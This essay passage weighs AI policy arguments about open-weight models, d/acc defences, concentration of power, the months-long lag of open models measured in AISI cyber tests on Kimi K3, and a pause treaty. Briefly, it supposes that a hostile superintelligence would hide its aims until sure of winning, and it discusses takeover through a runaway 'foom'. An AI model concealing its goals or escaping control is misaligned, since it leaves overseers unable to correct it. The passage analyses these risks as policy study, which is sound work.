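Buterin has a proposal for surviving in a world with many holders of powerful AI, which he called d/acc in an essay in late 2023. The d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and acc for acceleration. He argues that society should speed up technologies that protect people and put less effort into those that help attackers. Theo Jaffee, interviewing Shapira soon afterwards, listed four areas that d/acc covers: computer security, protection against disease, infrastructure that can withstand shocks, and conventional military defence.

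Shapira admired Buterin's essay for its account of the problem but not for its solution. If a defensive AI can solve problems in general, he said, "there's no containment boundary". Nothing confines such a system to defence, since someone could replace its goal. This is a good objection to relying on AI guards, but it has less force against the rest of Buterin's plan, d/acc, because nobody can repurpose air filters or masks to attack people.

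The balance depends on how fast defenders can respond to an attack. Suppose an engineered virus doubles its infections every four days and doctors notice the outbreak at 1,000 cases. Suppose defenders then need 100 days to design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, which is far faster than anyone has done it. In that time infections could double 25 times, a 33-million-fold increase, so the virus would spread through the whole population long before the vaccine arrived.

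Giving everyone better AI would speed up vaccination against a new virus less than one might expect, because designing a vaccine can already be quick. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. AI could shorten the trials and improve the factories, but people would still have to make and administer billions of doses.

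Two other measures would do more. If filters, masks and distancing stretched the doubling time from 4 days to 20, infections would double only five times in 100 days, reaching about 32,000. If routine sewage testing caught the outbreak at about 30 cases, defenders would have another five doublings in which to respond. Both measures have to be in place before the attack. They also work against a virus nobody has seen before, which matters because an attacker could release several at once.

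The attacker faces obstacles too. AI can supply knowledge, but someone still has to obtain the materials and do skilled laboratory work without getting caught or infected. The attacker also cannot easily test how well a new virus spreads among people. These obstacles could last for years, but they would protect us less if capable robots or unscrupulous contract laboratories could do the lab work.

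In computer security, defenders are better placed, because a patch is very easy to copy once someone has written it. But hospitals and water companies can take months to install one. A developer that keeps its weights closed can let defenders use a new model first, so that they have time to fix the flaws they find with it. If a developer publishes the weights without giving defenders this early access, attackers get the model on the same day they do.

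Whether defence wins depends on how easy an attack is, how fast it spreads, how many people might attempt it, and how much protection is already in place. Giving everyone equal AI immediately makes attacks easier and increases the number of people who might attempt them, while much of the protection takes years to build. This is a reason to build d/acc's defences before releasing the models that would make them necessary, though it doesn't prove that the equilibrium is lethal.

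### Tyranny or extinction

The most fundamental objection to Shapira from advocates of open weights is that keeping the weights closed gives whoever holds them control over the future. Jaffee asked him in 2023 whether giving a trusted group sole authority to build AI would raise the risk of centralised power. "Yeah, for sure," Shapira replied, and he called his side's plan "fraught with peril". He defended the AI Manhattan Project he favoured only on the grounds that the alternative was worse.

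This answer is honest, but it will persuade only people who already share his forecast, because calling the alternative worse doesn't help to decide whose forecast is right. A critic might think that permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, and that centralising AI would cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 1% but raise the chance of tyranny from 5% to 20%. The benefit would be 2 points and the harm half of 15, or 7.5, so the critic should reject the plan. Someone who weighed tyranny the same way but thought the plan would cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 30% should accept the same increase in the risk of tyranny.

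Shapira also can't dismiss tyranny as a lesser evil by his own standards. One of his tests for doom is whether the future will contain less value than the present, and a cruel and permanent world government could meet that test even if everyone survived. Roon separates tyranny from doom more clearly. In their debate on The Cognitive Revolution, he told Shapira that his estimate of about 1% for doom left out outcomes such as a military dictatorship run on AI, or one group's values prevailing for a very long time. His low estimate is therefore of little use to someone whose main fear is tyranny.

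Shapira's preferred policy, to stop building superintelligence, offers a better reply. If nobody builds it, nobody can use it to rule. A treaty would need powerful inspectors, and critics could reasonably worry about them, but inspectors who shut down data centres have far less power than the owner of a superintelligence. But companies have not stopped. If governments restricted the release of weights but let the laboratories keep building, they would get the concentration of power that Goertzel and Mostaque fear without the halt that is supposed to justify it.

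Someone who fears tyranny most therefore has good reason to reject a ban on release that isn't paired with other checks on power. But they should also doubt how much release would help, since the largest companies and states would still own most of the computing power. Outside inspection, public ownership and competition among several developers would limit the power of those companies and states more directly, and none of these requires letting anyone download the strongest models. Mostaque's citizen-owned firms could also work with closed weights, though he wants the weights open.

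Withholding weights is also easier to reverse than releasing them. A government alarmed by a laboratory's power can still regulate the laboratory, break it up or order it to publish its weights, but no government can take back a published model. That advantage lasts only while governments are stronger than the laboratories, so anyone relying on it has to act before the first superintelligence arrives.

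## What release changes when open models trail the leaders by months

Open models trail the best closed ones, so the first superintelligence will probably belong to a company that hasn't published it. On 24 April 2026, a viewer of Shapira's live show asked about open models such as Kimi beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Shapira replied that open models usually trail by about six months and that the lag would probably always be three to twelve months.

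Shapira thought the leading companies could tolerate open models trailing them by months if life stays normal. Amazon and Google make healthy profits from cloud computing even though rivals sell similar services, and he happily pays perhaps 20% more than necessary for his own servers. But he expects a foom, in which the leader's "three months will turn into infinity". Until then, he said, open rivals are "yet another pressure cooker element" for companies already worried about money and one another.

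### When a trailing model still matters

This answer weakens Shapira's other two arguments against release. If the leader's foom decides the future, it hardly matters that a stranger could give a weaker model a new goal, or that thousands of people with such models would not keep one another in check. Release would then matter only because people could do harm with open models before the foom, and because those models might make the leaders hurry.

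How far Shapira has to accept this depends on how long a foom takes. Suppose, for illustration, that six months pass between the day an AI can take over its own improvement and the day nobody can catch it. If open models are ten months behind, the leading AI is out of reach four months before anyone can download an AI that could start its own foom. If they are four months behind, such an AI comes out two months before that point, and anyone with enough chips can try to start a foom. A shorter lag therefore makes release more dangerous even if progress is fast, though the leader would still have a large advantage.

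If progress is slow, there could be years when models can help a criminal but can't run their own research. Shapira's first two arguments would then matter most, and a few months' lead would be less valuable. Defenders would also have more time. His forecast allows for both slow and fast progress.

### Measuring the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models trail closed ones in one dangerous skill, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require a security expert with a decade's experience.

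The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

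The narrowing is probably real, but the evidence is thin. It rests on two recent open models, and AISI gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. However, the researchers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underrated them. The figures cover only hacking, although AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put the general lag at four to eight months.

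A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the leader has improved in that time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now". In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from before those jumps. Open models' lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows.

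### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Mowshowitz was writing about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. Within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company had stopped taking new subscribers. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which let other companies run the model for the customers it had turned away.

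Estimates of K3's lag varied. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert thought the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, most likely six. Before the weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies judged K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and first gave it access to the network.

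Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy assume a few companies run the powerful models and can filter requests or check who their customers are (Clark, 2026). Nobody can impose such controls on everyone who downloads K3. Anthropic sells a closed rival to K3, but Clark is right about the controls.

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the weights, a group of American technology companies released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling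 Anthropic's technology, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The signers conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Their first argument is weaker while open models trail, because a defender with access to the best closed model is better equipped than an attacker with K3. Defenders therefore need that access more than published weights. Open weights still help defenders who can't afford the closed model or whose work it refuses to do.

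Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and well over a hundred other organisations signed. OpenAI and Google were missing at first, according to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, but both are on the final list. OpenAI joined on 25 July, amid reports that it was lobbying against open weights. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

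Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, which does not settle the hard cases. Shapira does not appear to have commented publicly on K3 or the letter, so his April remarks are the nearest thing to a response.

### How much pressure open models add

The signers praised open weights for creating competition among developers. Shapira fears that competition, so the two sides disagree more about whether release is good than about what it does.

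There is some evidence that release does put pressure on the leaders. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The closed models cost about 2.5 times and 45 times as much, far more than the extra 20% Shapira doesn't mind paying for his servers. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the day of the letter, and Spyglass interpreted the release as an attempt to relieve price pressure on Anthropic's more expensive model, Fable. An observer told Axios that the American laboratories were "clearly worried" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

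But pressure on prices might not make anyone build faster, because a company that loses customers to free models has less money for its next training run. It also has a stronger reason to start that run, since it can charge a high price only for what the free models can't yet do. As long as investors cover the losses, that incentive seems likely to outweigh the lost revenue, and companies would build faster, as Shapira fears.

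Closed rivals are a more immediate threat, however. William estimated at LessOnline that the leading laboratories are only a month ahead of the next few. If so, a laboratory that paused alone for two months would lose its lead to another closed company well before an open model caught up.

Open models would matter more if the leaders agreed to pause together. If the leaders stopped for a year while open developers elsewhere carried on, the open models would catch up in four to seven months at the present lag and then move ahead. The leaders would then be under growing pressure to abandon the agreement. Catching up would take longer if the open developers depend on distillation, because they would soon have nothing new to copy. How much K3 relied on distillation is disputed.

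Some of this pressure to race would exist even if nobody published weights. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, the Americans would still have had a Chinese rival a few months behind them. Publication adds sellers and lets customers run the model themselves. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) found seven companies offering K3 through one marketplace, though most charged the same basic price. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially. So a ban on publishing weights would remove some of the pressure, but probably not most of it.

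### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares Shapira's fear of superintelligence, thinks the lag is a good reason not to fight over open weights now. He described himself as neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He doubts that open weights can last, but would rather wait for events to show this than spend political capital on an immediate ban.

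He pointed out that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so hobbyists with open models aren't undermining a solution the big companies already have. If the companies do find one, their aligned AIs will be about six months ahead of the first dangerous open one. They can use that time to warn people and prepare, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

Shapira was more troubled by people misusing open models. But he argued that governments hate preparing for disasters and love reacting to them, so campaigners should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. A hostile superintelligence meets that test because it would hide until it was sure to win. Criminal hacking doesn't, because billions of dollars in damage would lead to a panicked ban long before the internet collapsed. He thinks bioterrorism would probably give a warning too, because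 AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to alarm the government.

A shorter lag weakens part of this argument, because warning people and installing patches takes time, however capable the AI that helps. If the lag falls from six months to four, defenders lose a third of their time. But the strength of their AI depends on how much the leader improves during the lag. If ability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the open models. If ability doubles every two months, a four-month lead makes the leader four times as capable. Defenders could therefore have better tools but less time to use them.

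Faster progress also makes a small first disaster less likely, as Alexander acknowledged. Bioterrorists are so rare that none might strike while AI is still only a modest help to them. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt once every two years on average, at random:

- If effectiveness doubles every six months, the nine doublings take 4.5 years, and the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 1 − e^(−2.25), or about 89%.
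- If it doubles every two months, they take 18 months, and the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%.

Alexander also expects AI to increase the number of attempts, which would raise both figures. Even so, the chance that governments get any warning in the second case is only about 50%, and not every attempt would alarm them.

The ban Shapira expects would stop the next release but leave the attackers' model in circulation. He can accept that if the first attack is small, because the models people have downloaded by then will be fairly weak, but if the first attack comes late, those models will be stronger. His neutrality is reasonable while open models are far from being able to help anyone kill thousands of people, but he offers no way to tell when they are getting close.

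### What a pause could reach

In June 2026, the US government banned Claude Fable, and Shapira saw the ban as a precedent for a pause. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he called the ban a clown show but was delighted that a government had proved it could act. He didn't mention that the ban was far easier to carry out because Fable was a closed model.

The pause Shapira wants would leave existing models in use. He said he would keep both Fable and Opus, Anthropic's other leading model, but permit "no more frontier capabilities upgrades for a while", adding that policy was not really his field. Such a pause could stop future open models, like closed ones, by preventing developers from training them. A treaty that banned large training runs would cover K3's successors without mentioning weights, provided China joined. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*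 (2025), by Aaron Scher, outlines such a treaty, with limits on research as well as training and an international body to monitor AI development. Scher acknowledged that checking compliance would be hard.

The treaty would have much less effect on what people do with models they already have. Fine-tuning uses too little computing for a limit on large training runs to catch it, and the limit wouldn't stop someone from writing a better script to turn an old model into an agent. Shapira would allow airstrikes as a last resort on a data centre that broke the treaty, but airstrikes couldn't get rid of weights already copied to thousands of private computers.

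A viewer raised a similar problem in April, asking whether a pause would come too late if existing models and computers were already enough for AGI. Shapira admitted that "we might already be too screwed", but he would still try, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and anything that delays one is worth having. He thinks a present-day laptop could run a mind much smarter than Einstein if someone found the right software, so he would also ban frontier research and monitor existing data centres, though the monitoring feels "icky as hell" to him. Even if the pause movement succeeds, he doubts that anything realistic would get his P(doom) below 30%.

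If he is right about laptops, controlling hardware won't be enough either, because people already own hundreds of millions of them. That weakens the argument in the forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* that halting chip production would bypass the problem of open models because chips are the only physical choke point. The right software might not need K3's weights, in which case withholding weights wouldn't prevent the worst outcome. If superintelligence needs enormous data centres instead, a treaty could prevent it, and the main danger from models people had already downloaded would be misuse.

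Shapira says that nobody knows where the safe stopping point is. This supports a further argument against release, which he hasn't spelled out. A government that paused too late could order companies to switch off their newest closed models and go back to older ones, but it could not do that with models they had published. While open models trail by four to seven months, the government has about that long to discover that the newest closed models are too dangerous and to stop anyone from publishing equally capable ones.
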